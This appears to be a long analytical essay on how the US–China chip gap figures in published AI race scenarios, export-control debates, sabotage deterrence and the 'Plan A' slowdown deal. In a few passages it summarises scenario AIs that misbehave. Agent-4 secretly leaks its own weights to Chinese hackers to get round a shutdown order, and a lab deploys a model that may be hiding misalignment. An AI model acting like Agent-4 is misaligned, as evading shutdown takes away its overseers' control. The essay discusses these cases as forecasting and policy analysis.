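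If research speed is proportional to compute, the March invasion produces a tie. The November invasion also produces a tie, whether or not OpenBrain merges with its rivals.

OpenBrain slows down successfully in *AI 2027* with a lead of only two months. The three-month result differs because the simulated OpenBrain has usually merged with its rivals as soon as the invasion happens. The merger helps the United States recover from the invasion, but it leaves OpenBrain with no second pool of American chips to bring in after it slows down, and OpenBrain can hardly buy new ones.

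The simulation is too pessimistic about the American position, however. In it, DeepCent's compute grows fivefold a year even after the invasion, though Huawei has depended heavily on Taiwanese dies and foreign memory. Compute inside China grew about 1.75-fold in 2026. Both simulated invasion dates have also passed without an invasion.

The forecast in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the leading American project more time to slow down than the story does. With a lead of three to six months and 1.5 to 2 times its Chinese rival's compute, the project could stop completely for 4.5 to 12 months before China caught up. The low end is barely longer than the story's four months, so the forecast supports a short slowdown better than a long one.

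Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ordinary safety rules would barely reduce the US lead. He estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. The leading safety bills mostly require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that complying would add about 1% to training costs, and that the next round of rules might add another 1%. A company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could then train one 9.8 times as large. If the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, that is a delay of about six days.

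He makes a good case about these rules, but following them is very different from shutting down the best model in the middle of an intelligence explosion. They also don't require companies to stop using an AI that fails a test. He acknowledges that much stricter rules might slow American companies substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may no longer be short of chips.

Alexander considers chip exports a far larger threat to the lead. He cites a projection that large sales of advanced chips to China could cut America's advantage in new compute from 10–30 times to about 2 times. If total stocks eventually reached that ratio, China might have 30% of world compute and America 60%. If China then pooled two-thirds of its chips under DeepCent, the company would have 20% of world compute, the case in which OpenBrain has no time to slow down.

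### Would a longer lead go into safety?

A company could also use a longer lead to get further ahead, as OpenBrain does in the race ending. Its lead grows by a month, which makes its leaders more confident. The worried researchers lose influence because nothing has gone visibly wrong.

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a reader's alternative to *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down instead of racing. In early 2026 OpenBrain is so far ahead in compute that no rival can threaten it soon, and it adopts a slower, cheaper approach that safety advocates support. But a severe depression has also made chips extremely expensive, so the company would have a reason to slow down even if it didn't care about safety. China then invades Taiwan because it can't keep up. The story makes it seem possible that a company with such a large lead would be cautious, but gives little reason to expect it.

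Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would also strengthen efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. This is plausible, since it is safer for a company to offer to slow down if it can keep the promise without falling behind. But Anthropic is also competing to build the most capable models, and it doesn't commit to using such a lead to pause.

A long lead could make China more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Chinese leaders expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months before them, they might consider attacking American data centers rather than accept defeat. A longer lead therefore gives OpenBrain more time only if China doesn't start a war in response.

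These examples show why a company would benefit from deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop and how much of its lead it would give up. Its leaders would then find it harder to treat every month gained as another reason to continue. OpenBrain's committee has no such rule. It decides during a crisis, and some of its voting members are executives who want to continue.

### American rivals one month behind

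The committee treats DeepCent as OpenBrain's only serious competitor. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. China is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2, but OpenBrain would lose first place to a rival with similar chips if it paused for just over a month.

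All three companies feel this pressure. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute it uses for safety from 4% to 9% after its AI causes four deaths in hospitals. Elaris keeps using AIs that reason in readable text because they are easier to monitor. Both fall further behind OpenBrain, even though Elaris has more compute. NeuroMorph can't rule out that its next model is hiding misalignment, but uses the model anyway because the company doesn't think it has time to investigate further.

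Close rivals also mean that the country loses less by shutting down its best model, because it can switch to the second-best one instead of going back to one from several months earlier. When evidence against Agent-4 appears, the government can have Elaris's AI test it, and Agent-4 tests Elaris's AI in return. The White House concludes from the results that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, and the government later moves most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris, which by then has absorbed NeuroMorph.

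China still takes the lead, because Agent-4 secretly let Chinese hackers steal its weights before the shutdown, and DeepCent uses them to improve its own AI. The AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would resist in a way like this, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* people shut it down without much trouble. OpenBrain's two-month lead would be worth very little if the model it was shutting down could leak its own weights to DeepCent.

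Real American companies have been closer to this second scenario than to *AI 2027*. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Anthropic pulling ahead in coding agents during 2026, then OpenAI catching up, with its GPT-5.5 widely considered as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A company in that position can't use the whole American lead over China for safety unless its domestic rivals slow down too.

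More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They believe their employers are close to fully automating that research and that doing so would pose serious risks. Under their proposal, the government would prepare a way to slow down before anyone had to decide whether to use it, and the choice would not be left to one company with a month's lead.

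## How other published scenarios treat the hardware lead

In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has twice as many chips as its Chinese rival in August 2027 and is about two months ahead. Other writers assume different gaps, and they disagree even more about what advantage a chip lead provides.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chip race at the center of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals could stop a country from using its lead by threatening sabotage. OpenAI published scenarios in Sam Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, and Anthropic did so in *2028*. Two Washington think tank reports, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), examine how each government might respond to the gap. *Europe 2031* adds a third region seeking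 chips.

| Work | Chip gap | What changes it | What a lead buys | How it ends | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 7 to 1 between countries, 2 to 1 between projects | Pooling, a merger | Months for safety work | AI takeover, or control by a few people | Forecasting nonprofit |
| *Situational Awareness* | US ahead, but China might build more | Power plants, chip factories | Time for safety work | A US-led coalition offers China a deal | Former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment firm |
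| *Superintelligence Strategy* | US ahead | Sabotage | Wealth and strength, but not dominance | Standoff | AI safety researcher and two technology executives |
| *AI Global Scenario-Planning* | Wider or narrower | US construction, Chinese chipmaking, export controls | Better models, but not always customers | Two American successes, two Chinese | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, controls tightened | About 11 to 1 | Enforcement | 12 to 24 months | Democracies set the rules | Anthropic |
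| Anthropic, controls loosened | Narrower | Smuggling, rented chips, legal sales | A few months at most | Neck and neck | Anthropic |
| *Europe 2031* | China has 11% of the world's AI power capacity, then 15% | Chinese growth, European investment | Leverage over suppliers | Europe has 5% or 15% | Project about Europe's place in AI |
| CSIS | 14.3 million chips to 4.6 million | Pooling | A place at the frontier | Open contest | Think tank |
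| CNAS | Starts from who has AGI | Progress in each country | Power, if the AI is put to use | Four phases, no single ending | Think tank |

### The chip race as it looked in 2024

Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected the largest training clusters to grow tenfold every two years, from about 100,000 H100s in 2024 to 1 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030. His 2026 figure was very accurate. Cottier and Bye estimate that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the processing power of about 1.1 million H100s.

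His fears about China have held up less well so far. He thought China might outbuild the United States because it adds power plants so quickly and because 7-nanometer chips could be good enough in large numbers. He also thought it could steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly secured American companies. China does have the power plants, but memory shortages and low yields have kept Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's.

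He also wrote that whether the lead is two years or two months could determine whether there is time for safety work. With a long lead, the United States could use part of it for alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The committee in *AI 2027* has a two-month lead, while the lead in Anthropic's better scenario is close to two years.

### Two futures set by export controls

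Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and the military balance to arrive by 2028. In both of its scenarios, the United States starts with far more chips, but Chinese models are only several months behind. The scenarios differ in what Washington does next.

In the first scenario, the US government funds serious enforcement against smuggling and cuts off Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centers. It also tightens controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance, and disrupts distillation. Chinese chipmakers stay years behind. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell little outside a narrow group of autocracies. The United States uses the time to secure its computer networks, write international rules with its allies and bargain with Beijing from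 a position of strength.

In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Washington loosens its limits on chip sales. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but the Chinese state puts them to use faster in the economy and in hacking. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries. China can spare the older chips for these data centers because it serves its home market with American chips it buys, smuggles or rents. This part is quite plausible. Huawei shelved its foreign AI chip sales in 2026 because it couldn't meet demand at home.

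The evidence for the chip gap is also good. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimates are similar, at just under 4% in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. In another study Anthropic cites, stricter controls would give America roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the simple lag formula, an elevenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 12 to 24 months, the same range Anthropic gives.

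But that calculation compares countries, and a race between projects could be much closer. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips in one project while the leading American company had a quarter of America's, the elevenfold gap would shrink to about fourfold, and the lead to between 7 and 14 months. Anthropic's first scenario has a small number of American companies at the frontier, so the American lead in it depends partly on China not building anything like *AI 2027*'s Centralized Development Zone.

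Both scenarios also leave out Beijing's choices about chip supply, with China taking every American chip it can get. But in 2026 the Chinese government kept most H200s out of the mainland, so US export policy affected China's chip supply much less that year than either scenario would suggest.

The two scenarios also change several policies at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 12 to 24 months comes from chips and how much from stopping distillation. Real policy has been more mixed. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to control remote access to chips, and in November BIS did much the same by regulation, but smuggling seems to have grown. By early December, Chinese models were up to nine or ten months behind according to the best available measurements, a longer gap than in Anthropic's second scenario but a shorter one than in its first.

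### Criticism of Anthropic's scenarios

The most detailed criticism is Jeffrey Ding's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions, starting with when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it in 2026 or 2027. The 2028 scenarios moved that date back, and Ding says he has heard that AGI is two years away since he started working on AI governance in 2017.

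A reader replied that Ding had hardly considered that AI might improve massively in a short time. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which partly supports the reader. Ding's argument is stronger on what happens after a model is built. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years", but Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they all took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and supply.

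Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers had to reorganize their work around the AI when they built a product using only AI-written code. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output. An army would have much more to reorganize, even if the AI were excellent.

Export controls deny China compute now, but they also give it a reason to build a chip industry that later controls can't restrict. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, this long-term drawback becomes more important relative to the early benefit.

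Ding also rejects the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI industry, because the two are not separate. For example, Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Much more would also have to happen for China keeping pace in AI to lead to authoritarian rule around the world. People once expected the internet to spread democracy almost automatically, and Ding thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake about AI and authoritarianism.

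Anthropic's case for a long lead rests partly on safety. It argues that when rivals are close, companies skip tests and governments avoid rules that might slow them down. It adds that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors raises the risk in some conditions and lowers it in others. This is weak evidence about the effect of a large lead, because the finding concerns the number of competitors rather than the gap between them.

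His better argument is that stricter chip controls would make China less willing to work with the United States on safety, especially if an agreement relied on monitoring the chips themselves. He accepts that the controls might be worth this drawback, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* goes further and welcomes near-parity, because global rules need both countries' consent. Anthropic instead expects Beijing to cooperate more readily when it is well behind. *AI 2027* gives some support to each view. In its race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions when he is losing, but the Americans refuse them because of their lead.

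Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that withholding chips preserves any lead. It estimates that the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington tightened its chip controls. But the gap might have closed faster without the controls, and two or three months is at the short end of the published measurements.

The Chinese response was mainly about diplomacy. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized it for advising Washington to slow China down instead of talking to it. The paper came out on May 14. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing that month and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

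### Compute and customers

OpenAI's paper, a short piece by the company's Intelligence and Investigations team, looks about two years ahead. *The Prompt* (2025), the OpenAI newsletter that carried it, presents the paper's four futures as depending on "shifts in compute, adoption, and trust". According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, the original chart plots America's relative computing capacity against its success in getting people to use its AI.

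In two of the futures, the country that leads in chips also leads in adoption. In "America's AI Century", the United States overcomes its shortages of power and building permits, greatly expands its compute, and leads in both models and adoption. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown put China ahead in chips, models and adoption.

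In the other two of OpenAI's four futures, the country that does better on compute does worse in the market. In "The US Standard", American construction slows and China gets more compute, but most countries still choose American AI because they trust it more. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute, but China wins customers with low prices, models adapted to their needs and large-scale deployment.

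In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain keeps its best AIs for its own research, and customers hardly matter. Whether adoption belongs in an AGI forecast depends on how soon AI research is automated. If a company can go from automated coding to superintelligence in a year, market share in a country like Indonesia makes no difference. If that takes ten years, market share could matter a lot, because sales pay for data centers and give other countries a reason to adopt one side's rules.

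Brannen gives no chip ratios, leads in months or probabilities, so events can do little to prove him right or wrong. He suggests watching Chinese progress on compute, market share by country, and adoption within the United States and China. OpenAI's *DeepSeek at 1*, a January 2026 follow-up that NetEase reposted, reports on all three. It calls compute China's persistent bottleneck and points to training delays, outages and late releases. Yet Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025.

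That combination looks most like "China's AI+ World". But OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who choose models individually and care about price. Revenue shows almost the opposite, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

### How a later date changes the advantage

Scenarios set in 2027 or 2028 favor the United States because China can't build a large chip industry by then. Later scenarios give China time to build one. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China develops its own lithography, the technology that export controls now do the most to keep from it.

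*Europe 2031* forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because ASML can make only so many EUV lithography machines. Growth was 3.4-fold a year and is now about 2.2-fold. The forecast expects about 700 EUV machines by 2031. In theory they could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onward, but other chips need them too, and memory and packaging are also scarce. It therefore puts AI compute at about 370 gigawatts, up from 30 at the start of 2026. A country that could make its own EUV machines might expand its AI compute much faster than the rest of the world, which would still depend on ASML.

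*Europe 2031* forecasts that China's share of AI power capacity will rise from 11% to 15%, while the United States will have just under 70%, about 4.6 times as much. But if China's chips remain as inefficient relative to everyone else's as they are now, its 15% of the power would provide only about 7% of the processing power.

Slower growth also helps the leader because, by the lag formula, the same chip ratio then gives a longer lead. If the leader's compute grows as fast as the world total and both sides share algorithms that improve threefold a year, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of 10 months at today's growth rate and 15 months at the rate forecast for 2031. At that slower rate, the American advantage could fall to threefold before the lead became shorter than it is now.

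That is true only while a follower is catching up with work that people have done. Once AIs do the research, each side's speed depends on how many chips it has at that moment. A threefold advantage is then worse for the United States than a fivefold one, and a leader that stopped would lose its lead sooner. So China could look just as far behind in 2031 as in 2026 and still be a much more dangerous rival if an intelligence explosion began.

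CSIS reaches the opposite conclusion, that delay favors the United States. It argues that China can put together enough chips to match American training runs for now, but will "hit a wall" when a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

The two views are compatible if they describe different periods. Until about 2030, China depends heavily on stockpiles, smuggling and a small domestic industry, and the number of chips a frontier project needs is growing faster than China's supply. After that, China may have its own EUV machines, and a slowdown elsewhere would give it a better chance to catch up. A takeoff in 2029 might therefore be worse for China than one in 2027, and one in 2036 much better.

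China's lithography schedule is the weakest part of any such forecast. CSIS relayed reports that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and hoped for 5-nanometer production by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. There was little sign of this by late 2026, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past 5-nanometer-class chips before 2030.

*Europe 2031* also considers what would happen if Europe tripled its share of compute from 5% to 15%. Chip factories are already running near their limits, so any extra chips for Europe would have to come from other countries' shares. The United States would lose about nine percentage points and China only 1.5, because China is already separating its supply from the West's. The American lead would barely change, falling from about 4.6 times China's compute to about 4.4 times. Europe would mostly gain protection, since other countries would hesitate to cut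 off its access to AI if it owned so many of the world's chips.

### What each government does about the gap

CSIS asks how a Chinese planner would make the most of too few chips. It expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled and rented chips. This threefold gap understates the American lead, because 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are mostly H20s, each equivalent to 0.15 H100s, and together they equal fewer than 300,000 H100s. But CSIS thinks the national total matters less than whether China can pool enough chips for one company to keep up, which is also the central assumption of *AI 2027*.

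CSIS's planner would first put one senior official in charge. China has partly done this, since Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads both the party's science and technology commission and the group that directs semiconductor policy. The planner would then pool chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, hide them, and look for ways around the technologies that America controls. CSIS mentions new kinds of chips, algorithms that need less compute, and training spread over several data centers. It compares this approach to electric cars, where China succeeded without first mastering the gasoline engine.

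China has pooled its chips into large clusters more slowly than CSIS thought it could. CSIS expected that China could already match the 100,000-chip clusters of the time and might keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 1 million chips. Horinger has passed 100,000 chips, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times its processing power.

CSIS treats the national computing network as China's most ambitious attempt to pool compute. It compares the network's 2025 target of 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) with 8,840 exaflops at five American AI developers. The comparison isn't very informative, because the network is a marketplace for computing services and its target is only a fraction of the national total that Chinese officials report.

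CNAS starts where most scenarios end, with AGI close or already built. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. CNAS thinks AGI would give a country power only if the country could use it for valuable work at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be impossible. A chip lead would therefore still be useful after AGI arrives, because running the AI cheaply takes compute.

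CNAS's advice to Washington changes with the phase. While both countries are trying to build AGI, the United States should keep its technology from helping China and find better ways to track the inputs to AGI. It should run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI. It should prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, the reverse of *AI 2027*, in which China steals from the United States. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together because the date a country acquired AGI may be unclear.

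The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* on nine yes-or-no questions, none of them about chips. It treats chip shortages and a crisis over Taiwan as causes that influence the answers. The questions give 512 possible combinations, and the think tank discarded those that seemed inconsistent or unhelpful. AI World lists the five resulting scenarios: Take-off, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Plateau. One question is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, as is true of every American lead in *AI 2027*.

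It also rules out an arms race unless AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, on the grounds that governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as urgent enough. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports in 2026 fits this reasoning fairly well.

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes eight possible worlds. It notes that Washington can make it harder for China to catch up by tightening export controls, but Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how hard catching up looks. If the chip gap is wide, China might concentrate on cheap, useful AI instead of racing, or it might fear falling behind and launch the crash program that *AI 2027* describes. Anthropic's scenarios don't consider the first possibility.

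### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one country seemed about to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would attack its AI project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Attacks might begin with spying and covert tampering, escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and end with missiles. If the United States and China both believe this, neither makes an all-out attempt at superintelligence. The country with more chips can still use them to grow richer and stronger, so the three authors favor export controls and more chip factories in the United States.

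For the threat to work, the weaker country has to notice the project in time and be able to do enough damage. A chip lead makes the project easier to notice, because gigawatt data centers are hard to miss, but harder to damage enough. If the project has twice the weaker country's chips, the weaker country would have to disable half of them to bring it down to its own level. If the project has five times as many, as OpenBrain does after the merger, the weaker country would have to disable four-fifths, and the leader would still have the better model.

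*AI 2027* is much more pessimistic about the weaker side's chances. In Dean's forecast, DeepCent slows OpenBrain by no more than 5%, because OpenBrain's AIs soon become far better hackers. If he is right, cyberattacks stop being a credible threat just as the leader approaches superintelligence, when the threat is most needed. China would have to rely on missiles instead, and American leaders might doubt that it would risk a nuclear war over a research project. This kind of deterrence therefore looks most credible early in the race, while the two sides are evenly matched at hacking and before either country knows it is losing.

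China may also find it easier to monitor American data centers than the United States does to monitor China's. CSIS suggests that China could hide AI clusters at aluminum smelters or near large dams, where nobody would notice the extra power use, and that the United States might learn of Chinese breakthroughs one or two years late. American data centers are far more visible. But Cottier and Bye studied Horinger by counting its cooling units, and placing a cluster at a smelter would not hide those.

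A February 2026 OpenAI paper on AI and international security considers the case where AI gives one country a sudden, decisive advantage. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), the weaker country must then choose between striking while it still can and accepting permanent inferiority. SLDinfo notes that there is no established way to measure a country's "Compute Mobilization Latency", presumably the time it needs to redirect its chips to an urgent purpose. A rival that could see only America's total compute might not know whether it had years or weeks to respond. An American plan to merge companies' chips at short notice, like the one in *AI 2027*, could make China more likely to strike first.

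A leader could also attack before its rivals do. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs". In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, countries deliberately make their compute vulnerable to one another.

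### What the authors stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial stake in the policies they discuss. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and doesn't offer Claude in China, so stricter export controls would hurt its competitors at little cost in sales. The controls would also leave more of a limited chip supply for American buyers, and Anthropic is one of the largest.

OpenAI's emphasis on adoption matches its efforts to sell AI to governments. Its *Chinese Progress at the Front* warns about Zhipu, which offers governments what some Chinese media call "China's answer to OpenAI for Countries". In Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane describes a "zero-sum game" in which about $175 billion of infrastructure funding will go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects. OpenAI hopes to win some of those projects.

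OpenAI has an equally large stake in compute. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI says it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and contrasts its 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. OpenAI has also urged the US government to secure computing capacity in advance, as it does with oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI writes that America's best future begins with solving the country's infrastructure bottlenecks, which are also OpenAI's largest business problem.

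The companies may still be right. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output agree with those of Epoch AI, which doesn't sell AI models. The companies' interests are clearer in the scenarios they left out. Neither wrote one in which strict controls push China into building a competitive chip industry sooner, although Anthropic mentions the worry and says there is little evidence for it. They also left out the possibility that an American company stays ahead of China but loses control of its own AI, as happens in *AI 2027*'s race ending.

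Other authors have interests too. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm focused on AGI around the time he published his essays, so he profits if investors come to share his expectations. When *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and worked for the US military. Science and Technology Daily is a Chinese state newspaper. The AI Futures Project says it aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*. It is a nonprofit with no chips or models to sell, but it campaigns for policies of its own.

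Ding was surprised that a paper from one of the world's most valuable private companies had produced so little debate in its first two weeks. He wrote that many of the people best qualified to criticize it now work for Anthropic or hope to, including several former Biden administration officials who helped shape AI policy.

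## The chip lead as bargaining power in scenarios of a US–China agreement

A country with a chip lead can also trade it for an agreement. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China's leader asks for a pause and the Americans turn him down because they are winning. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026, the two governments agree to slow down before either has won. The project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

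### What the two countries agree to

By the late 2020s in the scenario, new AI models have alarmed Washington several times. Officials realize that they can't control AI during a race, but analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. So the American president proposes joint regulation to Beijing. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why China would accept. Its leaders share the American worries about social upheaval and extinction. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

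Kokotajlo explained the terms in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both countries ban rapid intelligence explosions and make AI companies publish their research, which lets companies elsewhere catch up. The two countries also make new data centers easy to destroy if the deal fails. In the mid-2030s, they pause AI development when AIs are about as capable as top human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

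Neither government trusts the other, so each has to know where the other's chips are. Together they take control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because few companies design or make them. They then locate the existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centers that the other side can audit. Alexander says the monitoring technology needs another one or two years of work. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

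### Compute when the deal is made

In replies to readers of the launch post, the AI Futures Project put the scenario's world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. That total is ten times the figure at the end of 2025, so compute would have to grow 2.15-fold a year, a little slower than it has been growing.

If the United States still had 72% of the total and China 10%, as in Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold since 2022, the United States would have 144 million H100e and China 20 million. China could easily have less, since at the 2026 growth rate of about 1.75-fold a year, the compute inside China would reach only about 11 million H100e by then. The United States would enter the negotiations with 7 to 13 times as much compute as China.

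### Finding the chips

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare, though they might not. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says inspectors could find most chips by looking for huge buildings with their own power plants, then trace the rest through Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records.

Smugglers falsify sales records, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on finding the buildings that house the chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips in China made up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which is more than the share the plan allows for hidden chips. Those chips would be only 0.3% of the scenario's 2029 total, but smuggling hasn't stopped.

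The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it made a competent effort starting a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the chips later. A reader quoted these figures in a comment on *additional research for plan a*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project.

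Alexander describes the hidden 1.5% as a share of China's chips, but the supplement's wording suggests it is a share of the world's chips. If China has 20 million H100e, 1.5% of them is 300,000. If the hidden chips are 1.5% of the world's total and all of them are in China, they come to 3 million H100e, or 15% of China's compute. In that case, American inspectors could account for only 85% of China's compute, rather than the 98.5% in Alexander's summary.

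### What China could do with 1.5 million hidden H100e

A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would be nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. It would need about 1 gigawatt of power if the chips were as efficient as Nvidia's B200, or 3 gigawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site. China would have to divide the chips among many buildings or disguise some very large ones.

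The permitted projects would have about 100 million H100e for research, 67 times as much as the hidden project. If they could reach superintelligence in one more year with nothing holding them back, and research speed were proportional to compute, the hidden project would need 67 years. But extra compute probably brings diminishing returns, which would shorten that time. The table uses research speeds proportional to compute raised to the power of either 0.7 or 0.5.

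| Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of world compute | Permitted research compute | Years needed, power of 0.7 | Years needed, power of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 times as much | 41 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 times as much | 19 | 8 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 33 times as much | 12 | 6 |

In the scenario's branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why what seemed to be one year's work should take more than ten. The authors replied that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. The table gives similar results for a stock of that size. But with three times as many chips, China might finish before 2040 if returns diminish steeply.

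The calculation leaves out leaks, which would help the cheater. Plan A makes research public, so a covert project could read about every new method. To counter this, Plan A proposes suppressing algorithmic progress and letting the permitted AIs improve mainly through more chips, since "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". Another reader pointed out that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. A covert project that couldn't replace its chips would have great difficulty carrying out a ten-year plan.

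Several critics worry that someone will discover a much more efficient way to build AI. One of them estimates that the human brain performs about a petaflop, so the 1.5 million H100e in hidden chips could already run at least 1.5 million brains' worth of computation. The hidden project might then need only the right algorithm, and its 67-fold disadvantage in chips wouldn't protect anyone. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for a chip-based deal, though a hidden discovery would be just as dangerous without a deal.

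The authors are much more worried about covert projects if the deal begins after AI has automated coding, because hidden chips could then run AI researchers in secret. In the scenario, governments act about a year before that point. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal made in 2029 would come too late for the scenario's favorable estimates to apply.

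### Chips that either side can destroy

If a slowdown deal lets companies keep adding chips and then collapses after several years, both countries can start racing again with 10 or even 100 times as much compute, by Kokotajlo's estimate. Plan A therefore makes chips built after the deal easy to disable or destroy. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, while China built its own in Canada. Either country could then destroy the other's new chips without bombing the other's territory.

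The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, and the authors promised to cite that proposal after Hendrycks complained about the omission. The practical obstacles are large. A reader put Mongolia's grid capacity at about 2 gigawatts, while the scenario's 200 million H100e would need well over 100 gigawatts at the B200's efficiency. The authors replied that companies would have to build new power plants for their data centers anyway, and could build them in Mongolia.

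This arrangement favors the United States, because only the new chips are at risk. If the deal collapsed, the United States would still have its large lead in older chips, though years of public research would have let China catch up in models. If both countries restarted from the same level, each pooled its own chips and had AIs do the research, a sevenfold chip advantage would put the United States about five months ahead after six months. The advantage would fade as the older chips wore out, unless the deal let both sides replace them.

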